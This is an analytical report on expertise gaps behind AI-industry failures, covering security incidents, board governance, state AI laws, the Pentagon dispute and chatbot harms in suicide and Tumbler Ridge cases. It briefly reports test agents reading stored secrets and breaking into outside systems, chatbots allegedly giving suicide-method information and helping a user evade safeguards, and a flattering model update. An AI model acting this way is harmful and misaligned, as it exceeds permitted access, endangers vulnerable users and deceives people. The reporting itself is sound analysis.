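The attacker described in the European code of practice roughly matches level three. Companies mostly describe their defences in their own terms, which makes them hard to compare. The ASL-3 protections that Anthropic adopted in 2025 come close to level three but do not cover "sophisticated insiders". That year, xAI claimed that its protections could stop a motivated non-state attacker. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework recommended level two for most of its capability thresholds and level four for models that could automate AI research, but these recommendations do not show which level the company has reached.

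RAND's researchers did not think anyone could yet reach security level five, and they expected companies to need help from national security agencies to do so. Some of the knowledge it requires does not exist yet, so hiring more specialists would not be enough without new research. Levels two and three mostly require companies to apply known methods thoroughly.

Ordinary mistakes still happen. In spring 2026, attackers tampered with Axios, a software tool unrelated to the news outlet, and one of OpenAI's automated processes downloaded the malicious version. That process had access to a certificate used to prove that OpenAI's Mac applications are genuine. *OpenAI Identifies Security Issue Involving Third-Party Tool Axios* (Abraham, 2026) reports that OpenAI blamed a misconfiguration and thought the attackers had probably not obtained the certificate.

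RAND designed its security levels around human attackers, but in July 2026 OpenAI's own agents behaved like intruders. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Companies that have guarded mainly against outsiders now also need to protect their secrets from the models they are testing.

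Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's answers. Securing the weights doesn't prevent this, so a company also needs people who can spot suspicious patterns of use.

### Too few specialists, or too much haste?

In its April effort, Anthropic had to move about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. This gives some support to the view that AI companies have too little security expertise for what they are building. Anthropic's security team knew what needed doing, and the engineers helped do it, which suggests a shortage of people to do the work. The five states don't capture this kind of shortage well.

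Outsiders also proposed fairly ordinary remedies. After Anthropic's testing mishap, security experts quoted by Simmons (2026) recommended stronger operational controls. In a letter about Meta's incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called such misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and asked for federal testing standards. Standards would help mainly by requiring checks that specialists already know how to do.

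Another view is that the companies had security specialists but put speed first. Anthropic has admitted that by spring 2026 it was producing training environments faster than its systems could check them, and that human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the problems its monitors had flagged. OpenAI resumed testing two days after a serious break-in, which also looks hasty.

But security sometimes took precedence over other work. Anthropic's April effort took priority over research where necessary, paused most new product features, and reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems holding model weights or customer data. On 30 November Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, partly to improve security. He said no incident had prompted the delay. In this case, the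 knowledge reached someone with the power to act, and he was willing to delay training. Six weeks is a short time to prepare for attackers at level four, though, so the delay is better evidence of Anthropic's priorities than of how secure it will be in January.

Haste probably made the test incidents more likely, but unclear responsibility explains them better. Anthropic and Irregular each failed to check the connection, and OpenAI's separate teams had different parts of the warning. The case for haste would be stronger if security staff had asked for a check or a pause and been refused, but the published accounts contain no evidence of this. Another security expert on a board would have made little difference. Nakasone was on OpenAI's safety committee, as far as the public record shows, but the significance of the warnings was not clear even to the leaders in charge of responding to incidents.

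## Which failures came from missing legal or governance knowledge?

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, and four days later agreed to take him back. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him and had taken legal advice, so they must have lacked something else.

### Five days at OpenAI

The board had six members. Altman and Greg Brockman, the chairman, took no part in the decision. The other four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo of Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University. Sutskever was a leading machine-learning researcher, and because D'Angelo and McCauley had run companies, the group also appeared to have governance expertise. But none of the four was a lawyer. Three other directors had left earlier that year, including LinkedIn co-founder Reid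 Hoffman, who had long experience on company boards.

Toner said on *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that the four directors had told almost nobody except their lawyers, because they expected Altman to do everything he could to undermine them if he found out. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, got almost no warning.

The plan failed over a weekend. The board made Mira Murati, the technology chief, interim chief executive, but she soon campaigned for Altman's return. Her replacement, the Twitch co-founder Emmett Shear, threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs.

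OpenAI then had the law firm WilmerHale review the episode. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the directors had acted within their discretion and stated their reasons accurately, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that they had hurried, without giving important stakeholders notice, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. They had expected his removal to ease management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company.

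The two directors who oversaw the review, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back, and OpenAI did not publish the full report (OODA Loop, *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors*, 2024). WilmerHale also found that worries about product safety had not caused the dismissal, while Toner lists inaccurate information about safety processes among her reasons for distrusting Altman. These accounts can both be true, because a director can think a product is safe enough and still refuse to work with a chief executive who misreports how the company checked it.

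Sutskever largely agreed with WilmerHale about the preparation. In October 2025 testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit, he said the process had been rushed because the board was inexperienced in board matters. He had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way, which was a serious misjudgement, since many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion.

Investors could not outvote the directors, but the staff had leverage because they could threaten to leave together, and Microsoft had the money and computers to take them in. Governance experience would not have removed that threat, but it might have reduced the number of people who made it. Sutskever had written the other directors a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct, yet the chief executive they chose to replace Altman still had to demand evidence. An experienced director would probably have put Altman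 on leave during an outside investigation, found an interim chief who had read the evidence and agreed to stay, and prepared a fuller explanation for the staff. Toner could reply that each extra person made a leak more likely, which is a good reason for secrecy before the announcement but not for explaining so little afterwards.

The board therefore lacked leverage. It also lacked most of the governance knowledge it needed, since none of its members had managed anything like this. With better preparation, the directors might have won a proper inquiry or a negotiated departure, but they would still have struggled to keep Altman out when nearly the whole staff opposed it.

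OpenAI treated inexperience as at least part of the problem. It added three directors who had led large organisations: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, formerly of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, formerly of Sony; and Fidji Simo of Instacart. None was a machine-learning researcher, and because Sutskever had left, the board had none until Zico Kolter joined in August 2024. OpenAI also set up an anonymous hotline for employees, which is a better remedy than experienced directors if, as alleged, Altman withheld facts from the old board.

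### When a safety framework becomes law

Until 2026, an American company that broke its own safety framework mainly risked embarrassment. California's SB 53, in force since January, made the largest developers' frameworks binding. It applies in full to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Each must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, protects model weights and makes decisions. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

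New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is similar. Under the terms she agreed with the legislature, it takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature's original bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The agreed version dropped this ban, so both states mainly hold companies to promises the companies wrote themselves.

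The first public dispute about such a promise came within weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* described it as the first launch the company was treating as High capability in cybersecurity, though OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking its framework and therefore SB 53. The group argued that a model rated High for cybersecurity needs special safeguards against deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

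OpenAI replied that the framework requires these safeguards only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It acknowledged that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report released with the model.

| What the company knows about a High-cyber model | Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
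|---|---|---|
| It has long-range autonomy | Safeguards required | Safeguards required |
| It lacks long-range autonomy | Safeguards required | Not required |
| Tests cannot settle the question | Safeguards required | Depends on who must prove what |

OpenAI's reading makes sense to a researcher who considers the safeguards' purpose. A model that can write an attack but loses track of its plan after a few minutes is unlikely to do much damage on its own initiative. Colleagues who share that assumption don't need to write it down.

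A lawyer would first ask whether the condition was in the published framework on the day of the release. If it wasn't, the sentence in the safety report might be a change to the framework rather than an explanation of it, and SB 53 has rules about changes. The lawyer would also ask which side unclear wording would hurt. In contract disputes, courts often read an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it. But when a state seeks a penalty, courts often resolve ambiguity in the defendant's favor, so OpenAI could win even if the wording is unclear.

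The last row of the table matters most, because OpenAI told Nolan that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It relied on substitute tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, and concluded that the model "did not demonstrate" the ability. OpenAI had applied the precautions for cybersecurity without proof that the model was dangerous, but omitted them for autonomy because it lacked such proof. Researchers may have good reasons for treating the two differently, but OpenAI needed to state them in the framework. Otherwise, a critic can fairly ask why the burden of proof changed.

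Nathan Calvin of Encode read the documents and found them unambiguous. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach embarrassing because SB 53 lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed. A competent lawyer who read the framework alongside the test results would probably have told OpenAI to amend it before the launch, which would have taken little effort. OpenAI employs many lawyers, so if it wanted the narrower rule, it probably had the relevant knowledge but didn't consult it. Managers may also have overruled a lawyer who raised the problem, but nothing published supports this. In February, the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

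Giving the drafting to lawyers would create a different problem, because the easiest way to avoid breaking a promise is to make it vague. A framework full of phrases like "where appropriate" would protect the company much better than the public. The researchers who know what each safeguard is for need to draft it with the lawyers.

### Does the EU's research exemption cover escaped agents?

Lawyers disagree about what the EU's AI Act means. The Act exempts "research, testing and development" on models that are not yet on the market or in service, but it does not exempt tests in real-world conditions. It is unclear whether the exercises in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into outside systems still counted as tests.

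Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" exempts development and testing, and that its drafters never imagined agents escaping (reported in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told the regulatory news service MLex (2026) that the exemption can't create "a regulatory black hole" once an agent is operating in the real world.

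The European Commission has given two accounts of when the Act applies to internal testing. In September it told MLex that using a model internally might count as placing it on the market, in which case the Act could cover even tests from which nothing escapes. In October, according to Bot Mutiny, an unnamed official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could do so if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as the official believed had happened with Hugging Face. A company that wants to obey the law needs to know which account applies, because only the first could subject ordinary tests to the Act.

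The Commission has nevertheless begun to act. It sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, and it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more documents after finding the ones they had volunteered insufficient. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the first requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of. By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations in December or January and thought the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

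The legal question will stay open until a court rules on it or legislators amend the Act, whereas scientists can sometimes settle an open question with an experiment. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that it would need updating if the exemption turned out to cover such incidents. He also said that the Commission's plan to assess each case separately does not give companies enough certainty.

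People already knew that the exemption was unclear. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argued a year earlier that the Act's research exceptions did not fit how AI researchers work, and proposed changes. The Act's preamble even mentions problems of controlling models among the risks it addresses. So the drafters knew that a model might slip out of control, but they wrote the exemption as if research would stay in the laboratory. An alignment researcher asked to look for gaps in the exemption might have found this one, so the failure came partly from not consulting people with machine-learning knowledge.

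Clearer law probably would not have prevented the break-ins, because the staff did not mean to let the agents attack anyone, but it might have led the companies to check their test environments more carefully. Other laws may also apply. A legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, and OpenAI says the suit is completely without merit.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense differs from failures caused by missing legal or governance knowledge, because the company knew what it was refusing and had lawyers throughout. Its contracts barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, but the department wanted a right to "all lawful uses". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, drew partly on his machine-learning expertise in response, arguing that Claude was not reliable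 enough for lethal autonomous warfare.

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a "supply chain risk" and that no military contractor could do any business with it. His department used two statutes, so the dispute went to two courts.

In August, the US District Court for the Northern District of California set aside the designation under the older statute, from 2010 (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). That statute concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a system or otherwise subvert it. The judge found that open disagreement over a contract is not sabotage, and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

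In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the 2018 statute covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority thought manipulation required no bad motive, while Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought it required deception. The majority had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under the narrower law.

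The judges could reach different conclusions while agreeing on how Claude works. Anthropic can't access a copy that the military is already running, but it shapes each new version through training. The appeals judges treated that influence as a risk because the department will need new versions. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. The California judge noted that other companies' models are black boxes too, so this could not justify singling out Anthropic. A machine-learning expert could explain the facts to both courts, but that would not settle what "manipulate" means.

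More legal expertise could not have given Anthropic a reliable forecast either. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* includes a brief from 149 former judges supporting Anthropic, yet the company lost before the three judges hearing the case. Its lawyers could have warned it that the law was unsettled and that the government might retaliate, but a company that considered the two restrictions essential could reasonably have made the same choice anyway. Anthropic's loss in Washington is therefore poor evidence that it lacked legal knowledge.

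The government's conduct looks worse. Its lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. A competent procurement lawyer would have spotted this before the announcement, so either nobody asked one or Hegseth ignored the answer. The department's rules also required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Instead, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote a four-page memorandum while negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Michael said his office had taken over such assessments because of its expertise, but the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that nobody had changed the rule. Michael also warned in March that Anthropic might shut Claude off during a military operation, but he left this claim out of his next statement a week later.

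The department and its contractors test each Claude model before using it, so the knowledge needed to correct that claim was available. This part of the case fits the unconsulted state. But if the California judge was right that Hegseth wanted to make an example of Anthropic, Hegseth might also have ignored a careful intelligence assessment.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

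## Which failures came from missing knowledge of the field where harm occurred?

Some of the gravest harms linked to chatbots involve suicide, children and a school shooting. The people who know most about these are psychiatrists, child development researchers and threat assessors, who judge whether a person is likely to commit violence. AI companies mostly brought them in later than the biologists and security engineers who work on pathogens and hacking, but that does not establish that the delay caused the harm.

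### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. They allege that Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it, and that over several months it gave him information about suicide methods, discouraged him from turning to his family and offered to help him write a note. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm and that nobody intervened. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* (2026), by the parents' law firm, Edelson, presents this as part of a pattern, though the firm has an interest in finding one.

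OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025, arguing that Adam had misused the product, that he had been suicidal before he used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times. The case appears undecided. Similar suits have followed, including one described in CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (2026). Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

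Even OpenAI's version of events suggests that clinical knowledge was missing. OpenAI had trained the model to recommend a crisis line, which is standard advice, but a clinician whose patient had ignored that advice dozens of times would try something else. There was also a machine-learning problem. OpenAI acknowledged on the day the lawsuit was filed that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations.

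### What the clinicians changed

Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners, from a network of nearly 300 clinicians, had helped improve these responses. Some wrote ideal answers, and others rated the model's. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 responses from the updated GPT-5 and earlier models.

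| Sign of trouble | Share of weekly users | Number if 800 million people use ChatGPT | Fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, as clinicians judged | Automated test score, previous GPT-5 and updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 39% | 27%, then 92% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 52% | 77%, then 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 42% | 50%, then 97% |

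The shares are uncertain because such conversations are rare and hard to detect, and one person can appear in more than one row.

The clinicians' ratings are better evidence than the automated scores. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad answers, had outside experts review them, and then used the guides to both train and score the model, so a high score partly reflects how well the model learned the guides. Neither the ratings nor the scores measure whether users fared any better.

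The clinicians agreed with one another on 71 to 77 per cent of the answers. If they had rated half the answers undesirable, chance alone would produce 50 per cent agreement, so their agreement was roughly halfway between chance and unanimity. If a company hires one psychiatrist, another might well dispute that psychiatrist's opinion in about one case in four, so a panel is much more useful than a single appointment for judgements like these.

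The speed of the improvement is awkward for OpenAI because it suggests that the necessary knowledge had been available for some time. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it was still working on better benchmarks for mental and emotional distress, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). It deployed the update, which clinicians had helped to develop, a couple of months later, on 3 October.

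OpenAI already tested new models for their answers about suicide and self-harm, and in October 2025 it added emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to its standard tests. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) refers to more than two years of work with mental health and safety experts, so that work began by spring 2024, around the time GPT-4o came out. The company therefore had access to some of the relevant specialists, but until late 2025 its launch tests covered only part of what they knew. The same gap had let the flattering GPT-4o update through that April. This failure is closer to the unconsulted state than to the absent one.

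### A council that can only advise

OpenAI announced an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* lists eight members, mostly researchers who study technology and mental health. By mid-2026, OpenAI's own page, *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), listed six members and no longer included Sara Johansen of Stanford or Andrew Przybylski of Oxford.

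The council meets regularly and advises on matters such as how to tell parents that a teenager may be in distress. It has no power over releases, and OpenAI wrote that "we remain responsible for the decisions we make". None of the founding members specialised in suicide prevention, as the article *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included* pointed out. That was a strange omission two months after the Raine lawsuit, although some clinicians in OpenAI's larger network do specialise in it.

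On the day OpenAI announced the council, Altman also announced that ChatGPT would offer erotic conversation to verified adults. The council's members reportedly warned unanimously that this could make people emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that children would find a way in, but OpenAI continued anyway. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* adds that the company's age-checking system at one point mistook about 12 per cent of underage users for adults, which would have given them access.

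In March 2026 OpenAI shelved the feature indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the decision to all three groups, so outsiders can't tell how much the council's advice mattered. OpenAI kept building the feature for at least about five months after it had the specialists' warning or could have had it by asking.

### Meta's rules on conversations with children

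In August 2025 Reuters revealed parts of an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots were allowed to say. The rules allowed a chatbot to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta confirmed the document's authenticity and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman called the passages erroneous and inconsistent with company policy.

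Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules. Reuters did not mention a child development specialist among them. Meta may still have consulted one, since it has outside advisers on young people's safety, but there is no public evidence that it did.

Missing expertise was probably not the main problem. People don't need training in psychology to see that a company's chatbot should not flirt with children. Yet reviewers from several professions approved a rule that almost any parent would have rejected. Perhaps each reviewer looked only for problems in their own field, or few of them read all 200 pages closely. A developmental psychologist would be much more useful on harder questions, such as the age at which most children understand that a friendly program isn't a friend, or how a chatbot should respond to a 15-year-old who declares love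 for it.

Later evidence about a related product suggests that Meta overruled its specialists. In January 2026 Reuters reported on internal documents that New Mexico had filed in a lawsuit against the company. According to the state, safety staff had warned that Meta's AI companions could have sexual conversations, and Mark Zuckerberg approved minors' access to them anyway. Meta accused the state of picking documents selectively. The dispute concerns companion characters, so it doesn't show whether anyone objected to the written rules.

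### The account OpenAI banned before Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then killed five pupils and an educator at the local secondary school before killing herself. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's automated system had flagged her ChatGPT account because she had described scenarios of gun violence.

OpenAI accepts much of what happened next. Human reviewers examined the account, and the company banned it but did not tell the police. *OpenAI Flagged a Mass Shooter’s Troubling Conversations With ChatGPT Before the Incident* (Christian, 2026) relays the Wall Street Journal's report that employees had urged leaders to alert the police and leaders declined. O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister that the company had not identified "credible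 and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

The wording of the rule, and the people who apply it, then changed in stages.

| Date | When OpenAI would tell the police | Who judged |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | If it found credible and imminent planning | Human reviewers and company leaders |
| August 2025 | It "may" do so if there was an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others | A small team trained on its usage policies |
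| February 2026 | If there may be an imminent risk, even when the user has not discussed a target, means and timing | The same kind of reviewers, with mental health and behavioural experts for difficult cases |
| April 2026 | It notifies them whenever the risk is imminent and credible | As before, now described as using structured criteria |

The August wording appears in Mother Jones (2026), and the April rule appears in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). O'Leary wrote that the consultation with mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts took place "several months" before her letter, so OpenAI began it before the shooting. She also wrote that the company would have referred the banned account to the police under the new rule.

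Altman apologised to the town in April, and British Columbia's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). Survivors and victims' families filed seven lawsuits in April and 30 more in September (The New York Times, 2026). The plaintiffs contend that OpenAI should have told the police, and those who sued in April also claim that GPT-4o played a crucial role in the shooting (Michigan Public, 2026), though no court has established that it did.

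In September, Mother Jones published what it described as the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) noted that the magazine did not disclose its sources. The magazine's reporter told Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, that the chatbot had taught the shooter to get around its own safeguards and that he was still waiting for answers from OpenAI. If the conversations are genuine, OpenAI's failure was much more serious than not sending a referral.

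### What a threat assessor would have looked for

Threat assessors distinguish making a threat from posing one. In 2002, the US Secret Service and Department of Education published a study of 37 school attacks. Fewer than a fifth of the attackers had directly threatened their targets beforehand, but in about four-fifths of the attacks someone else had known of the idea or plan. Assessors call this kind of disclosure "leakage". They also look for fixation on violence, suicidal thinking, access to weapons and an interest in earlier attackers.

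A threat assessment team, which typically combines mental health and law enforcement experience, then contacts families, schools and police, because each usually has only some of the relevant information. In this case, the shooter had a history of suicidal thoughts and involuntary hospital treatment, and had left school years earlier. Police had gone to her home in 2023 after she started a fire. At one point they had also confiscated guns from the home and later returned them, though these were not the guns she used.

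OpenAI's reviewers couldn't see any of this, but they could tell that the information was missing, and an assessor would have treated that gap as a reason to make a call. The company's rule instead depended on whether the conversations themselves showed imminent planning. Research already more than twenty years old showed that this was a poor test.

A ban can also make matters worse. A source with decades of experience in threat assessment told Mother Jones that perpetrators often get around bans and carry on. The Tumbler Ridge shooter had a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI's system for catching repeat offenders missed until the police released her name. A moderator who enforces usage policies can reasonably regard a case as closed once the account is gone, while a threat assessor would regard it as barely started.

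Two of the five states apply here. Leaders overruled the employees who wanted to call the police, and apparently no threat assessor took part in the decision. OpenAI told the news site Futurism in July 2025 that it had hired a forensic psychiatrist, whose field is close to threat assessment, but nothing published shows whether the psychiatrist was at OpenAI in June or saw the account. A competent assessor would probably have referred the case, and OpenAI now accepts that it should have done so.

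It is much less certain that a referral would have saved anyone. Police already knew about the shooter and had not prevented the attack. Michael German, a civil liberties advocate and former FBI agent, told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring produces many false alarms and that police often respond badly to real ones. OpenAI also wanted to avoid the distress of an unnecessary police visit. These concerns are sensible and familiar to assessors, and a trained team would have had ways to check quietly before any police visit.

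Legal expertise would not have settled the matter because, as CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic for internet policy, notes, no clear framework requires AI companies to alert the authorities. The Logic quotes Canada's justice minister, Sean Fraser, criticising how OpenAI assessed the credibility and imminence of threats. In March the company agreed to involve Canadian privacy, mental health and police experts in reviewing high-risk cases from Canada, according to Engadget's *Canadian government says OpenAI will take further steps to strengthen safety protocols* (2026). Canada's AI safety institute obtained OpenAI's protocols in April and began a report on them, according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026).

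### Why the biologists came first

It is fairly clear that OpenAI sought expertise in biological risk and cybersecurity before expertise in mental health and police referrals. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, it had more than 50 outside experts attack the model, including specialists in biological risk and cybersecurity. Some testers came from healthcare, but OpenAI's full-time psychiatrist, its well-being council and the advice it received on police referrals became public only in 2025 or later. Anthropic followed a similar order. Biosecurity specialists were testing its models in 2023, and it announced work with ThroughLine, a crisis support organisation, in 2025.

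One explanation is that companies wrote their safety frameworks around catastrophes. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's SB 53 uses a lower threshold of more than 50 victims in a single incident. The eight deaths in Tumbler Ridge meet neither definition, and suicides in separate homes do not count as a single incident.

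Each week, 1.2 million people show signs of suicidal planning. If bad answers led one in 10,000 of them to kill themselves, a rate chosen purely for illustration, 120 people would die each week, and none of those deaths would count as a catastrophe under the California law.

The people who wrote these frameworks also cared about ordinary violence. In a January 2026 essay quoted by Mother Jones, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that "a disturbed loner can perpetrate a school shooting" but probably can't release a plague. He worried that AI might remove this limit. If it did, one attack could kill more people than every school shooting combined, so it made sense to test models for biological weapons risks early. But a company that could afford to hire virologists could also afford psychiatrists, and the two don't compete for the same jobs.

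The frameworks also explain only part of the delay. They explain well why bad mental-health results could not block a launch in early 2025, but they have little to do with the police referral, which came under OpenAI's usage policy, or with Meta's chatbot rules. In those two cases, the companies seem to have treated harm to individuals as content moderation, which means checking whether a message breaks a rule, while clinicians and threat assessors ask what is happening to the person who wrote it.

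Money probably mattered too. Few customers notice a filter on virology, and no product team planned to sell help with pathogens. But making a chatbot less warm, or having it end long conversations, may drive away the users who talk to it most. An anonymous senior person in the industry told Mother Jones that companies tend to marginalise safety as they compete for growth and engagement. This is one person's opinion, but it is consistent with OpenAI's persistence with adult mode.

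### Could anyone have foreseen these harms at such a scale?

Companies can reply that no specialist has experience treating hundreds of millions of people. Many of these harms affect a fraction of a per cent of users, so a careful trial with 1,000 people might include one or two affected users, or none. Some effects also take months of conversation to appear.

Even so, the general danger was foreseeable before Adam Raine's death. In 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard published an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* asking whether chatbots would feed delusions in people prone to psychosis. OpenAI discussed emotional reliance in its August 2024 safety report on GPT-4o. That October, a mother in Florida sued the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Nobody could have predicted which users would come to harm, but a company with 800 million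 users could expect that some would. Drug companies similarly expect rare side effects and keep looking for them after a drug goes on sale.

Scale is a better defence for failing to find dangerous individuals. Suppose that 100 of the 800 million users are planning an attack, and that a filter catches 99 of them while wrongly flagging one innocent user in 10,000. It would still flag about 80,000 innocent people, or roughly 800 for every attacker. No company could sensibly send all those names to the police, so OpenAI needs trained people to sort through them.

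That defence doesn't help OpenAI much over Tumbler Ridge, where it needed a threat assessor for only one case. The filter had already picked out the account, reviewers had read the conversations, and some reviewers were worried enough to argue for calling the police.

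## Which failures came from missing machine-learning or measurement knowledge?

Failures of machine-learning knowledge don't seem to occur mostly in laws, even though AI companies employ many of the world's leading machine-learning researchers and parliaments employ very few. Specialists can defend the best-known legal thresholds, and several embarrassing technical mistakes happened at companies with many specialists.

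### Counting operations

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as a possible systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, unless the developer can show otherwise. California's SB 53 uses 10<sup>26</sup>. Legislators wanted a test they could apply before anyone knew what a model could do. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, explains the appeal of a computation threshold. More computation has tended to produce more capable models. Developers can estimate the amount before training starts, and outsiders can check it. Computation is also expensive, so a threshold mostly catches companies that can afford to comply.

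The numbers have different origins, and nobody has found that models become dangerous at either one. The EU's was close to the frontier when legislators agreed on it in December 2023, since outside estimates put the training of GPT-4 at about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. California's comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, whose drafters wanted to catch future models. No publicly known model had reached 10<sup>26</sup> at that point. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's legislators kept the number.

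For an ordinary language model, engineers estimate training computation by multiplying the number of parameters (the model's weights) by the number of tokens (the pieces of words in the training text), and then by six. As the model reads a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, so the total is six operations per parameter per token. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

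$$6 \times (4.05\times10^{11}) \times (1.56\times10^{13}) \approx 3.8\times10^{25}$$

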